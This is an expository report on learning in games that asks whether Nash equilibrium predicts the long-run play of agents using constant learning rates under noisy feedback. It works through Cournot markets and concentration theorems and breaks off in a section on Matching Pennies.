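# Does equilibrium analysis predict the long-run play of learning agents under persistent noise?

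## From equilibrium to a forecast of long-run play

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of actions, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own action. Economists and computer scientists use equilibria to predict what firms, bidders and drivers will do. Increasingly, the agents are programs. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads all use algorithms to make strategic decisions. Some writers now use equilibria to predict the behavior of AI agents that meet repeatedly.

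Such a prediction rests on an inference in four steps:

1. The agents' incentives define a game.
2. The game has an equilibrium.
3. Agents that learn from experience reach the equilibrium.
4. So the equilibrium forecasts what the agents will do.

Writing down the game is a modelling task that can be done well or badly, but one can usually prove that the game has an equilibrium. Nash showed that every game with finitely many actions has one if agents may randomize. A game with continuous actions has one if each agent's payoff is concave in its own action and the action sets are closed, bounded and convex.

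The doubtful step is the claim that learning agents reach the equilibrium. The definition of equilibrium does not involve time, feedback or error. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, recall that economists came to rely on this claim after computer scientists proved that finding an equilibrium is intractable even in two-player games. A common reply to that result was that "the players will eventually get there." This reply is a claim about how learning rules behave, and it can be false.

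### A game with two numbers

Suppose two agents each choose a number, x₁ and x₂, over and over again, with payoffs

u₁ = −x₁x₂ − x₁²/4  and  u₂ = x₁x₂ − x₂²/4.

Agent 1 does better when the two numbers have opposite signs, and agent 2 does better when they have the same sign. Each also incurs a penalty that grows with the size of its own number. Agent 1's best reply to x₂ is −2x₂, and agent 2's best reply to x₁ is 2x₁. Both agents are at a best reply only when both play 0, so (0, 0) is the only Nash equilibrium.

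If the agents start at (0.8, 0.4) and each round both play their best reply to the other's last number, they move to (−0.8, 1.6), then to (−3.2, −1.6). Their distance from equilibrium doubles every round.

A more gradual rule follows the payoff gradient, the rate at which an agent's payoff changes with its own action when the others' actions are fixed. In this game the gradients are v₁ = −x₂ − x₁/2 and v₂ = x₁ − x₂/2, which equal −0.8 and 0.6 at (0.8, 0.4). If each agent moves by one tenth of its gradient, play moves to (0.72, 0.46). The distance from equilibrium falls from 0.894 to 0.854 and keeps falling with further steps. The game and its equilibrium are the same as under the previous rule.

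The factor of one tenth is the learning rate, or step size, written γ: how far an agent moves in response to one piece of feedback. Gradient steps belong to a wider family called regularized learning, or "follow the regularized leader" (FTRL), which Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, study in general form. Each agent i keeps a running total yᵢ of its feedback v̂ᵢ and plays a smoothed best response to that total:

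yᵢ ← yᵢ + γv̂ᵢ,  xᵢ = the action that maximizes ⟨yᵢ, xᵢ⟩ − hᵢ(xᵢ).

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is largest for actions that point the same way as the total. The function hᵢ, the regularizer, is a penalty that keeps the agent from leaping to an extreme action on slight evidence. Two choices of penalty are standard:

- Half the squared length of the action gives gradient steps with projection: the agent plays the permitted action nearest to its total. If any number is permitted, the action simply equals the total, as in the example above. If only numbers from −1 to 1 are permitted, a total of 1.3 produces the action 1.
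- Negative entropy, for an agent that picks at random from a finite list, gives exponential weights: the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its total. Suppose one action has earned 12 so far and another would have earned 10. With γ = 0.1 the agent picks the better one 55 percent of the time, and with γ = 1 it does so 88 percent of the time.

Real feedback contains errors. *Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) lists faulty measurement, noisy transmission and payoffs that are themselves random as sources. The usual model adds an error with mean zero and variance at most σ² to the true gradient. This report is about persistent noise, which is error that does not fade over time and is not damped by a shrinking learning rate.

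### Strongly monotone and null-monotone games

Whether gradient steps lead towards equilibrium depends on how the agents' gradients fit together. Write v(x) for the list of all agents' gradients at the profile x. A game is strongly monotone if there is a number λ > 0 such that, for every two profiles x and x′,

⟨v(x′) − v(x), x′ − x⟩ ≤ −λ‖x′ − x‖².

Strong monotonicity means that if two copies of the game start from different profiles and both follow their gradients in continuous time, the gap between them shrinks at a rate of at least λ. Equilibria don't move under these dynamics, so the gap between two of them could not shrink, and a strongly monotone game therefore has at most one. In the game with two numbers, the left side of the inequality is exactly −½‖x′ − x‖², so λ = ½.

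Without the costs, the payoffs are u₁ = −x₁x₂ and u₂ = x₁x₂. The left side is then zero for every pair of profiles, which makes the game null-monotone. Its gradients neither narrow nor widen the gap between two copies. The equilibrium is still (0, 0), but agents that follow their gradients continuously circle it forever at their starting distance. Agents that move in steps end up slightly farther away. With γ = 0.1, for example, one step takes them from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.76, 0.48). If each number is the average of an agent's random choices between +1 and −1, this game is Matching Pennies, in which the second agent wins when the choices match and the first wins when they differ.

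Lotidis and colleagues classify standard models of competing producers as strongly monotone, and two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions as null-monotone, but many games are neither.

### Vanishing and constant learning rates

If actions in the game with costs can be any number and each round's feedback contains fresh noise with a total variance of 1, then at γ = 0.1 the gradients move the agents halfway to equilibrium in about 15 rounds. In the long run, the noise keeps them moving around the equilibrium at a root-mean-square distance of 0.34. At γ = 0.01, this long-run distance drops to 0.10, but getting halfway takes about 140 rounds.

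A learning rate that shrinks over time removes the lasting error. The classical recipe, due to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, puts two conditions on the rate γₙ in round n:

Σγₙ = ∞  and  Σγₙ² < ∞.

Under the first condition, the step sizes sum to infinity, so the agents cannot get stuck short of the equilibrium. The second condition limits the noise. An error in round n shifts an agent's total by γₙ times the error, so the variance of the combined shocks is at most σ²Σγₙ². With γₙ = 1/n, this bound is less than 1.65σ², and the combined effect of the remaining shocks shrinks to zero while the gradients keep moving the agents.

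Mertikopoulos and Zhou proved that regularized learning under these conditions converges to the equilibrium with probability 1, however large σ is, in a class of games that includes every strongly monotone game with bounded action sets. For learning rates of the form 1/n^β, their theorem requires β above one half when feedback is noisy, but allows any β between 0 and 1 when it is exact. In *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games*, Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018) proved convergence for agents that observe only their own payoffs, not gradients.

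A theorem supports the equilibrium forecast for agents whose learning rate gradually shrinks to zero, but few deployed systems learn this way. *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation* (Lauand and Meyn, 2024) reports that practitioners most often use a constant rate, while theorists prefer a vanishing one.

One reason to use constant learning rates is that decreasing rates slow convergence. With γₙ = 1/n in the game with costs, agents need until about round 4,000 to halve the distance from equilibrium they had in round 1,000. Constant rates are also easier to calibrate and maintain in large systems, as Lotidis and colleagues note.

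The third reason is that the equilibrium can move. If it moves in round 1,000, agents with the vanishing rate take those same 3,000 rounds to make up half the lost ground, while agents with γ = 0.1 take 15. *SALAD* (2025) explains that mobile networks keep the rate constant to follow such changes when they adjust transmissions to the state of the radio channel. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) gives an error bound for a learner with a moving target. The part due to noise grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate and the part due to lag falls with the square of the rate, so the best rate for a target that keeps moving is some positive number.

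Lauand and Meyn conclude that constant learning rates, though common in practice, are justified only in select settings because they can bias the result. A forecast still has to cover constant rates, because people run agents that use them. *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize* (2024) summarizes recent work showing that, with a constant rate, convergence with probability 1 is no longer guaranteed and the most one can get is convergence in distribution. Play keeps moving, but the probabilities of finding it in each region settle to an invariant distribution, which a further round of learning leaves unchanged. If the process is ergodic, this distribution also gives the share of time that a single long run of play spends in each region.

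### Four forecasts

People who say that learning agents "reach equilibrium" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The strongest forecast is that play converges, meaning that for any distance, however small, play eventually stays within that distance of the equilibrium. Persistent noise and a constant learning rate rule this out when the equilibrium lies in the interior of the action sets, because every new error moves play again.

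A weaker forecast is that play stays near equilibrium most of the time, which requires specifying a distance and a share of time. In the game with costs, the root-mean-square distance is 0.34 at γ = 0.1, so play spends at least 88 percent of rounds within a distance of 1 from equilibrium. At γ = 0.01, it spends at least 98 percent of rounds within that distance. Play is concentrated near equilibrium when most of the invariant distribution lies within a stated distance of it, though play can still make rare, long excursions. Lotidis and colleagues prove a concentration bound of this kind for strongly monotone games in general.

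One can also forecast the time average, the mean of play over all rounds so far, but it may reveal little about play. In the costless game, agents that circle the equilibrium smoothly from (0.8, 0.4) have a time average that tends to (0, 0), yet they never come closer to (0, 0) than 0.89. Some of the oldest positive results concern time averages. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that in two-player zero-sum games the frequencies of actions converge to a Nash equilibrium if each player always best-responds to the other's past frequencies. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) places this result at the start of this literature. The average is enough for some purposes, but agents collect their payoffs from the actions they play, which is why Mertikopoulos and Zhou insist on analysing the sequence of play itself.

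The weakest forecast concerns regret: how much more an agent would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight. Low regret is easy to achieve. For exponential weights with k actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a learning rate ε, a bound in Hartline's review implies an expected regret per round, after n rounds, of at most

ε + (ln k)/(εn).

An agent that knows n can choose ε to balance the two terms, which keeps its regret below 0.017 per round with two actions and 10,000 rounds. If the agent keeps ε fixed as play continues, its regret bound levels off at ε. With ε = 0.1, it may therefore keep losing up to 0.1 units per round relative to the best fixed action.

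If all agents have low regret, the record of play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution π over whole action profiles s such that no agent i would expect to gain by committing in advance to a single action a while the others go on as before:

Σₛ π(s)uᵢ(s) ≥ Σₛ π(s)uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)  for every agent i and every action a,

where s₋ᵢ stands for the actions of the others. A Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition, but in a Nash equilibrium the agents randomize independently, and here their actions may be correlated. The link to learning is almost a matter of definition. Take π to be the record of play, and the shortfall in the inequality is the agent's regret per round. *The concentration game* (2026) states the approximate version: regret of at most ε per round for every agent makes the record an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium.

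That condition allows agents to play dominated actions in every round. Suppose two agents choose between A and B, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Add actions A′ and B′, which count as A and B for matching but reduce the payoff of the agent who plays them by 0.1. A′ is dominated by A because it is worse whatever the other agent does, and B′ is dominated by B for the same reason. If the agents alternate in step between both playing A′ and both playing B′, each earns 0.9 per round. An agent who switched to playing A in every round, or B in every round, would average only 0.5, so neither agent has any regret.

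In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct no-regret algorithms that converge to coarse correlated equilibria made up entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Swap regret is a stricter measure. It compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by replacing each action with another throughout, such as playing A every time it had played A′. Agents that kept playing dominated actions would do badly on this measure. But Piliouras and colleagues show that play can remain chaotic even when swap regret falls at the best possible rate.

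### No learning rule works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments may depend on everyone's actions and on its own payoff function, but not on the other agents' payoff functions. Regularized learning is uncoupled, and so is nearly anything one would call learning from experience.

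In one of their examples, three players stand in a circle, and each chooses between two actions and wants to differ from the next player. In equilibrium, each player chooses either action with probability one half. A small change in player 3's payoffs shifts player 1's equilibrium probability and leaves the other two at one half. Player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at the shifted probability in the original game while the others play one half. The rule therefore doesn't correct a small displacement of player 1 from equilibrium. The same holds for the other two players, and a linear approximation around the equilibrium shows that the equilibrium cannot be stable in the way the proof requires.

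The theorem leaves some possibilities open. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) found that uncoupled rules with random experimentation and a two-period memory reach pure-strategy equilibria in games that have them. Their earlier paper mentions uncoupled rules, due to Dean Foster and Peyton Young, under which play is near equilibrium most of the time but moves away from it infinitely often. An impossibility result about convergence therefore need not apply to a forecast of how much time play spends near equilibrium.

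*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) later removed the restriction to uncoupled rules, proving that in some games no dynamics of any kind converge to the Nash equilibria. Biggar and colleagues point out that the proof relies on a demanding definition of convergence and on a game with numerical coincidences that almost all games lack. Without that definition and those coincidences, convergent rules do exist, but even a single step of the ones they describe appears to be intractable to compute. They know of no rule with easily computed steps that converges in all games, and they conjecture that none exists unless finding an equilibrium is itself easy.

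Researchers have responded by narrowing the question to particular classes of games. *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) describes current work as trying to enlarge the classes in which learning succeeds and to understand the failures elsewhere. Every positive result therefore applies to some class of games, and anyone who uses an equilibrium as a forecast has to show that their game belongs to that class.

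## Competing producers with noisy feedback: play stays near equilibrium

Producers who sell the same good and decide only how much of it to make play a game that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838. In the version with linear demand, N firms choose quantities x₁, …, x_N, and the good sells at the price a − b(x₁ + … + x_N). The price slope b is the amount by which one more unit on the market lowers the price. Firm i pays a cost cᵢ per unit, so its payoff is

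uᵢ = xᵢ(a − b(x₁ + … + x_N) − cᵢ),

and its payoff gradient is

vᵢ = price − cᵢ − bxᵢ.

Selling one more unit earns the firm the price minus the cost, but it also lowers the price of the xᵢ units it already sells. The firm can estimate this gradient, the net effect on its profit, from the market price and its own records, without knowing its rivals' costs or quantities. The estimate will contain errors, since the price may reflect a temporary shock to demand and the firm may misjudge the slope of the demand curve by a different amount each time.

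To see that the game is strongly monotone, take two profiles x and x′ and write dᵢ for the difference in firm i's quantity. The firm's gradient then differs by −b(d₁ + … + d_N) − bdᵢ. Multiplying by dᵢ and adding up over the firms gives

⟨v(x′) − v(x), x′ − x⟩ = −b(Σdᵢ)² − bΣdᵢ² ≤ −b‖x′ − x‖²,

so λ = b. The pull is stronger in some directions than in others. When output shifts from one firm to another and the total stays the same, the first term is zero and the pull is b. When all firms expand by the same amount, the pull is (N + 1)b. Lotidis and colleagues obtain these two numbers as eigenvalues of the game's matrix of second derivatives (with the sign reversed), and *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) finds the same pair for a Cournot market in which the competitors are countries. The economic reason for the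 gap is that too much total output lowers the price for everyone, which gives every firm a reason to cut back. A wrong division of output leaves the price where it was, and only the effect of each firm's own sales corrects it.

### A bound on the distance from equilibrium

Play would converge to the equilibrium x* if the learning rate shrank to zero on a suitable schedule, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues confirm for Cournot markets. If the rate is constant, a short calculation gives the firms' typical distance from x*.

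Suppose the firms take gradient steps. Firm i observes its true gradient plus an error, and V denotes the list of all these noisy gradients. In one round play moves from x to x + γV, or to the nearest permitted profile if that point breaks a limit on quantities. Moving to the nearest permitted profile never increases the distance to x*, so the new squared distance is at most

‖x − x*‖² + 2γ⟨V, x − x*⟩ + γ²‖V‖².

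When we average over the errors, they cancel in the middle term because their mean is zero, and strong monotonicity makes what remains at most −2γλ‖x − x*‖². Squared errors are never negative, so they don't cancel in the last term, which averages γ²(‖v(x)‖² + σ²), where σ² is the total variance of the errors. On average, each round therefore shrinks the squared distance in proportion to its current size and adds an amount that stays positive even at the equilibrium.

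If the equilibrium lies in the interior of the action sets, the true gradients are zero there. Let ℓ be a number such that ‖v(x)‖ is at most ℓ times the distance to equilibrium (in the Cournot game ℓ = (N + 1)b), and let Dₙ be the mean squared distance after n rounds. Then

Dₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 2γλ + γ²ℓ²)Dₙ + γ²σ².

In the long run the shrinkage and the addition balance. Setting Dₙ₊₁ equal to Dₙ gives

D ≤ γσ²/(2λ − γℓ²),

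provided that γ is below 2λ/ℓ². For small learning rates this is close to γσ²/(2λ). The typical distance is the square root of D, so firms that want to halve it must cut their learning rate to about a quarter.

If the mean squared distance from equilibrium is at most D, then by Markov's inequality, play is farther than r from equilibrium in at most a fraction D/r² of rounds. If the fraction were larger, those rounds alone would raise the mean squared distance above D.

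### Two firms

Two firms each have a unit cost of 1 and sell at a price of 10 minus total supply. Their profit gradients are v₁ = 9 − 2x₁ − x₂ and v₂ = 9 − x₁ − 2x₂, and both are zero when each firm makes 3 units. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 9 per round. Each firm estimates its gradient with an independent error of variance 1, so σ² = 2.

Because the gradients are linear, one can calculate the long-run behavior exactly. Let T be the deviation of total output from 6, and let Δ be the difference between the two firms' outputs. From one round to the next,

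T becomes (1 − 3γ)T plus γ times the sum of the errors, and
Δ becomes (1 − γ)Δ plus γ times their difference.

Both the sum and the difference of the errors have variance 2. At γ = 0.1, the long-run variance of T is 0.02/(1 − 0.7²) = 0.039, and that of Δ is 0.02/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.105. The squared distance from equilibrium is (T² + Δ²)/2, which averages 0.072. The limits on quantities have little effect, because each firm's output has a standard deviation of 0.19 and would have to fall by 3 to reach zero.

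| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance from equilibrium | 0.072 | 0.0067 |
| Typical (root-mean-square) distance | 0.27 | 0.082 |
| Upper bound on the mean squared distance, γσ²/(2λ − γℓ²) | 0.18 | 0.010 |
| Standard deviation of total output | 0.20 | 0.058 |
| Standard deviation of the difference between the firms | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Rounds needed to halve a difference between the firms | 7 | 69 |

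For most purposes the equilibrium is a good forecast here. At γ = 0.1 the price stays within a few tenths of 4, and the fluctuations cost each firm 0.02 per round, about 0.2 percent of its profit. The forecast is more accurate for total output, and hence for the price, than for each firm's share of the market.

The correlation between the firms' errors also matters. If one shock to demand misleads both firms equally, their outputs never drift apart and the mean squared distance falls to 0.039, but total output fluctuates more, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A forecaster who knows only the variance of each firm's error cannot tell these cases apart.

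### The theorems for regularized learning

The calculation above covers gradient steps. Lotidis and colleagues prove similar results for regularized learning in general, first in continuous time, where agents adjust at every instant and the noise is Brownian motion W, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. In their opening example, u₁ = (x₂² − x₁²)/2 and u₂ = −u₁. Each agent's gradient is minus its own number, so the equilibrium is (0, 0) and λ = 1. The agents do not affect each other's learning at all, which makes the example easy to solve. With noise of strength s, each number follows

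dX = −X dt + s dW,

the equation of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, and the solution is

X(t) = X(0)e^(−t) + s∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−u)) dW(u).

The influence of the starting point and of every past shock fades exponentially. In the long run, new shocks replace old ones as fast as those fade, so each number has a variance of s²/2 and the pair's mean squared distance from the equilibrium is s². The long-run distribution is a Gaussian centered on the equilibrium. The share of time that play spends more than a distance r from the equilibrium is exactly e^(−r²/s²), which is about 37 percent for r = s, 1.8 percent for r = 2s and 0.01 percent for r = 3s.

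Learning in rounds behaves much like the continuous model when the steps are small. An error variance of 1 per firm at learning rate γ corresponds to s² = γ. For the two firms at γ = 0.1, with pulls of 1 and 3, the continuous formula gives a mean squared distance of 0.067, while the exact value is 0.072.

For any strongly monotone game with an interior equilibrium and noise in every direction, their continuous-time theorem gives a share of time within r of at least 1 − R²/r², where

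R² = ds²/(2λK).

Here s² is the largest noise variance in any direction, d is the number of dimensions of the joint action, and K measures how strongly the regularizer curves (K = 1 for gradient steps). The printed theorem omits d, but the proof requires it. With d = 2, the formula gives the same mean squared distance as the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck example.

In discrete time, the corresponding radius is

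R² = γ(σ² + β²)/(λK),

where β bounds the size of the true gradients. (The paper introduces β as a smoothness constant, but the proof uses it as this bound.) The theorem has three parts:

- From a start outside the ball of radius r around the equilibrium, with r > R, the mean number of rounds until play first enters the ball is at most F₀/(λγ(r² − R²)). For gradient steps without limits on actions, F₀ is half the squared starting distance.
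- If the equilibrium is interior, play has exactly one invariant distribution, and the probabilities of finding play in each region converge to it from every starting point.
- The long-run share of rounds within r of the equilibrium is at least 1 − R²/r², for every r > R for which the ball fits inside the action sets.

F₀ is the starting value of the Fenchel coupling, which replaces the squared distance in the proof. The replacement is necessary because the noise acts on the agents' running totals, while strong monotonicity concerns their actions, and a regularizer can bend the relation between the two. For a running total y the coupling is

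F = h(x*) + h*(y) − ⟨y, x*⟩,

where h is the sum of the agents' regularizers and h*(y) is the largest value of ⟨y, x⟩ − h(x). It is zero only when y leads the agents to play x*, and it is always at least K/2 times the squared distance between play and x*. From there the argument runs as before: the pull lowers F on average, and the noise raises it.

Proving that a single invariant distribution exists takes more work. Lotidis and colleagues first discard changes in the totals that do not alter play. With exponential weights, for example, adding the same constant to every total leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the totals could drift without affecting play. They then show that the noise can carry the remaining process into any region in a single round, and that play returns to a ball around the equilibrium in a finite mean time. From any point in that ball, there is at least some fixed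 probability that the process's next position is drawn from a distribution that is the same for every starting point. Each such draw in effect restarts the process independently of its history, so it cannot have two different long-run distributions.

The discrete-time bound is numerically weak. Suppose each of the two firms can make at most 4.5 units. The gradients are largest when both firms make nothing, where β² = 162. At γ = 0.1 this gives R = 4.05, while the farthest permitted profile is only 4.24 from equilibrium. The largest ball around equilibrium that fits within the permitted profiles has a radius of 1.5, so the theorem guarantees no share of time near equilibrium. At γ = 0.01, R is 1.28, and the best guarantee is that play spends 27 percent of rounds within 1.5 of equilibrium, although its typical distance is 0.082.

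The weakness comes from β, which uses the largest gradient anywhere in the game for every round, even though gradients are small in the region where play usually stays. For the same reason, R stays positive when σ = 0, although gradient steps without noise converge exactly if γ is small enough. The bound γσ²/(2λ − γℓ²) goes to zero as the noise does, but it applies only to gradient steps. The general theorem shows that concentration does not depend on a particular regularizer and that the radius shrinks at least as fast as √γ. One has to calculate or simulate the actual distance from equilibrium in a given market.

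### How soon the forecast applies

An invariant distribution is of little use as a forecast if play takes a million rounds to approach it. Lotidis, Bambos and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance and concentration properties of gradient-based learning in games*, bound the speed for projected gradient steps on closed and bounded action sets. Their method is to run two copies of the game from different starting points with the same noise. If the noise is simply added to the gradients, it cancels when one subtracts one copy from the other. Strong monotonicity then pulls the copies together, and the mean squared gap shrinks each round by at least the factor

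ρ = 1 − 2γλ + γ²NL.

Here L is a constant such that, when the profile changes, the mean squared change in each agent's noisy feedback is at most L times the squared distance between the two profiles. The factor is below 1 when γ < 2λ/(NL). If the second copy starts from the invariant distribution, it keeps that distribution, so the first copy's distribution must approach the invariant one.

Lotidis and colleagues measure the remaining gap by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The gap between the distribution of play in round n and the invariant distribution shrinks geometrically, in proportion to ρ^(n/2). The record of play up to round n approaches the invariant distribution more slowly, at the rate 1/n, because it includes the early rounds.

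In the two-firm market L = 5 and NL = 10, so the condition is γ < 0.2. This is sufficient but far from necessary. The exact recursions for T and Δ are stable up to γ = 2/3, where total output begins to overshoot by more than it corrects. For N firms that threshold is 2/((N + 1)b), so a rate that is safe with two firms can be too fast with twenty. (A later case, a traffic game, concerns what happens beyond such thresholds.)

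If both firms start from zero output, the theorem gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the record of play after 1,000 rounds and the invariant distribution. The bound is 0.08 at γ = 0.1 and a looser 0.44 at γ = 0.01.

The same paper gives a concentration bound that does not require an interior equilibrium. If G² bounds the mean square of each agent's feedback (true gradient plus error), the share of time play spends farther than r from equilibrium is at most γNG²/(2λr²). This bound has the same weakness because G² also includes the largest gradients. With capacities of 4.5 and γ = 0.1, it gives no information about distances below 2.9.

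### The center of the distribution

The long-run mean of play can also differ slightly from the equilibrium. In the two-firm market, the gradients are linear, so the effects of deviations above and below the equilibrium cancel, and each firm's long-run mean is exactly 3 units. With curved demand, they may not cancel. Suppose a single firm producing z units above its best quantity has a gradient of −z + z²/5 in the region where it operates. The mean gradient must be zero in the long run, because otherwise the mean quantity would still be changing. The mean of z is therefore one fifth of the mean of z². For small γ, the mean of z² is proportional to γ, so the error in the mean quantity is too.

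Vlatakis Gkaragkounis, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Methods in Variational Inequalities*, proved this for a broad class of problems that includes smooth, strongly monotone games without limits on actions. The long-run mean differs from the equilibrium by γ times a fixed vector, plus terms of order γ². They also proved that the time average converges to this long-run mean, so averaging over many rounds removes the fluctuations but not the gap between the mean and the equilibrium.

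An analyst can remove much of this error by running the process at learning rates γ and 2γ and subtracting the second average from twice the first, which cancels the leading term. Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal (2026), in *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size*, combine this with going through a finite data set in random order without repeats, and reduce the error in the mean to order γ³. These methods help an analyst compute an equilibrium from noisy data, but they do not bring competing firms closer to equilibrium. Firms play one sequence of quantities, not a combination of two, and market shocks do not come from a finite data set that firms can go through in this way.

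### Rare long excursions

Gaussian errors can be arbitrarily large, so every region of the action sets has positive long-run probability, and play visits each one infinitely often, including those far from equilibrium. In continuous time, Lotidis and colleagues show that play in strongly monotone games returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, with probability 1. Play can still concentrate near equilibrium, because infinitely many visits to distant regions can take up a tiny share of the time.

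In the two-firm market with Gaussian errors and γ = 0.1, play is more than 1 unit from equilibrium in about 17 rounds per million. At γ = 0.01, the share is below one in 10⁴⁰, so the excursions the theory predicts will never occur in practice. If the firms started from zero output, they would in principle return to it, but only in about one in 10²⁰⁰ rounds.

Markov's inequality gives much larger figures for distances above 1, up to 7.2 percent of rounds at γ = 0.1 and 0.67 percent at γ = 0.01. The bound holds for every kind of error with the given variance, and some kinds produce many more excursions than Gaussian errors do. Suppose each firm's estimate is exact in 99 rounds out of 100 on average, and wrong by +10 or −10 in the other. The variance is still 1 and the mean squared distance is still 0.072. But at γ = 0.1 every error moves a firm's output by 1 unit in a single round, so play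 is about 1 unit from equilibrium in roughly one round out of 50.

Anyone whom a single large deviation could harm therefore needs to know the shape of the error distribution as well as its variance. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) uses large-deviations theory, the mathematics of very improbable events, to estimate how often a learner with a constant learning rate moves against its gradient for a long stretch. Those estimates are for one learner minimizing one function and do not necessarily apply to several agents with different payoffs.

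### Simulations

Lotidis and colleagues simulated a two-agent game on the unit square in which the first agent maximizes, and the second minimizes,

f(x₁, x₂) = −(x₁ − 0.5)² + 0.5x₁x₂ + 2(x₂ − 0.5)².

The game is strongly monotone with λ = 2, and its equilibrium is (20/33, 14/33), or about (0.61, 0.42). The agents used an entropic regularizer and received gradients with Gaussian errors. The researchers tested two learning rates (0.1 and 0.5) at each of two noise levels (standard deviations of 0.5 and 1). For each combination, they ran 100,000 simulations of 100 steps from random starting points and plotted where play ended. The end points clustered around the equilibrium, more tightly at the lower learning rate and the lower noise level.

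These plots show the distribution of play in round 100, which need not be the long-run distribution. A second set of simulations used 100 runs of 10,000 steps per setting, with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5 and noise levels from 0.01 to 1. It recorded the average final distance from equilibrium and how long play took to come within 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 of equilibrium. These runs are long enough for the slower learning rates, but 100 final positions are too few to detect events as rare as the excursions above.

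In the paper on projected gradient steps, Lotidis and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of 1,000 steps each. In their game, one agent minimizes and the other maximizes x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂, and the equilibrium is (0, 0). (The paper prints the payoffs with the signs reversed.) The end points again spread out as the learning rate γ or the noise increased. One can calculate by how much if actions have no limits. Each step at γ = 0.1 then multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.65 before the noise adds to it, so 1,000 steps are more than enough to reach the long-run distribution. With an error standard deviation of 0.5, the typical long-run distance is 0.12 at γ = 0.1 and 0.41 at γ = 0.5. On a square that runs from −1 to 1, 0.41 is hardly "near equilibrium", although the game is strongly monotone and every theorem about its invariant distribution may still hold.

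### What the results assume

The concentration results rest on conditions that a real market may not meet:

- The game stays the same. Demand, costs and the set of firms do not change while the firms learn.
- The errors have mean zero. If both firms overestimate their gradients by 0.3 on average, play gathers around 3.1 units each instead of 3, and no reduction in γ corrects this.
- The errors are independent from one round to the next, though they may be correlated between firms within a round. According to *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (2026), research on noisy learning in games has mostly worked under this assumption.
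- The variance of the errors has an upper limit that holds at every profile. If the slope of demand varies at random, a firm's error grows with the quantities on the market, and only limits on capacity keep the variance bounded. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) lets the noise grow with the actions for this reason. Loizou, Berard and Gidel (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent and Consensus Optimization for Smooth Games*, had already proved geometric convergence to a neighborhood of the solution without a bounded-variance assumption, under a different condition on the feedback.
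- For the general discrete-time theorem, the errors include a smooth random component that can take any value. The result for projected gradient steps drops this condition but requires that the feedback not change too abruptly with the actions.
- The general theorem also needs an interior equilibrium for its invariant distribution. If the second firm's unit cost were 6, the first firm would make 4.5 units, the price would be 5.5, and the second firm would make nothing. That equilibrium lies on the boundary, and only the result for projected gradient steps covers it.
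- All firms use the same constant learning rate, and for projected gradient steps it must be below the stated threshold.
- Each firm reacts only to its accumulated gradient feedback. A firm that remembers a rival's past conduct and punishes it is playing a different game.

Strong monotonicity, on the other hand, is more than the calculation needs, because the derivation compares play only with x* and never uses two arbitrary profiles. Vlatakis Gkaragkounis and colleagues allow the pull towards the solution to fall short by a fixed amount κ, so that it is at least λ‖x − x*‖² − κ. Emmanouilidis and colleagues give the example

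f(x, y) = x² + 7 sin x + xy − y² + 7 cos y,

which has λ = 1 and κ = 25. The waves can push play away from the solution nearby, and the condition guarantees a pull only at distances above 5. The bound on the long-run mean squared distance is then proportional to the larger of κ and γ, divided by λ, so below a certain learning rate further reductions no longer improve it. And if the pull is exactly zero, as in Matching Pennies, nothing offsets the γ²σ² that the noise adds in every round.

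## Matching Pennies: noise drives play away from the mixed equilibrium

Without its cost terms, the game with two numbers is null-monotone. Together, its gradients, v₁ = −x₂ and v₂ = x₁, always point at right angles to the line between the current play and the equilibrium (0, 0), so continuous play without noise circles the equilibrium.

Now add Brownian noise of strength s to each gradient. The squared distance from equilibrium then changes by

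d‖X‖² = 2s² dt + 2s X·dW.

The last term has mean zero and the gradients contribute nothing, so the expected squared distance at time t is ‖X(0)‖² + 2s²t. This grows without bound because there is no pull toward the equilibrium to balance the noise.

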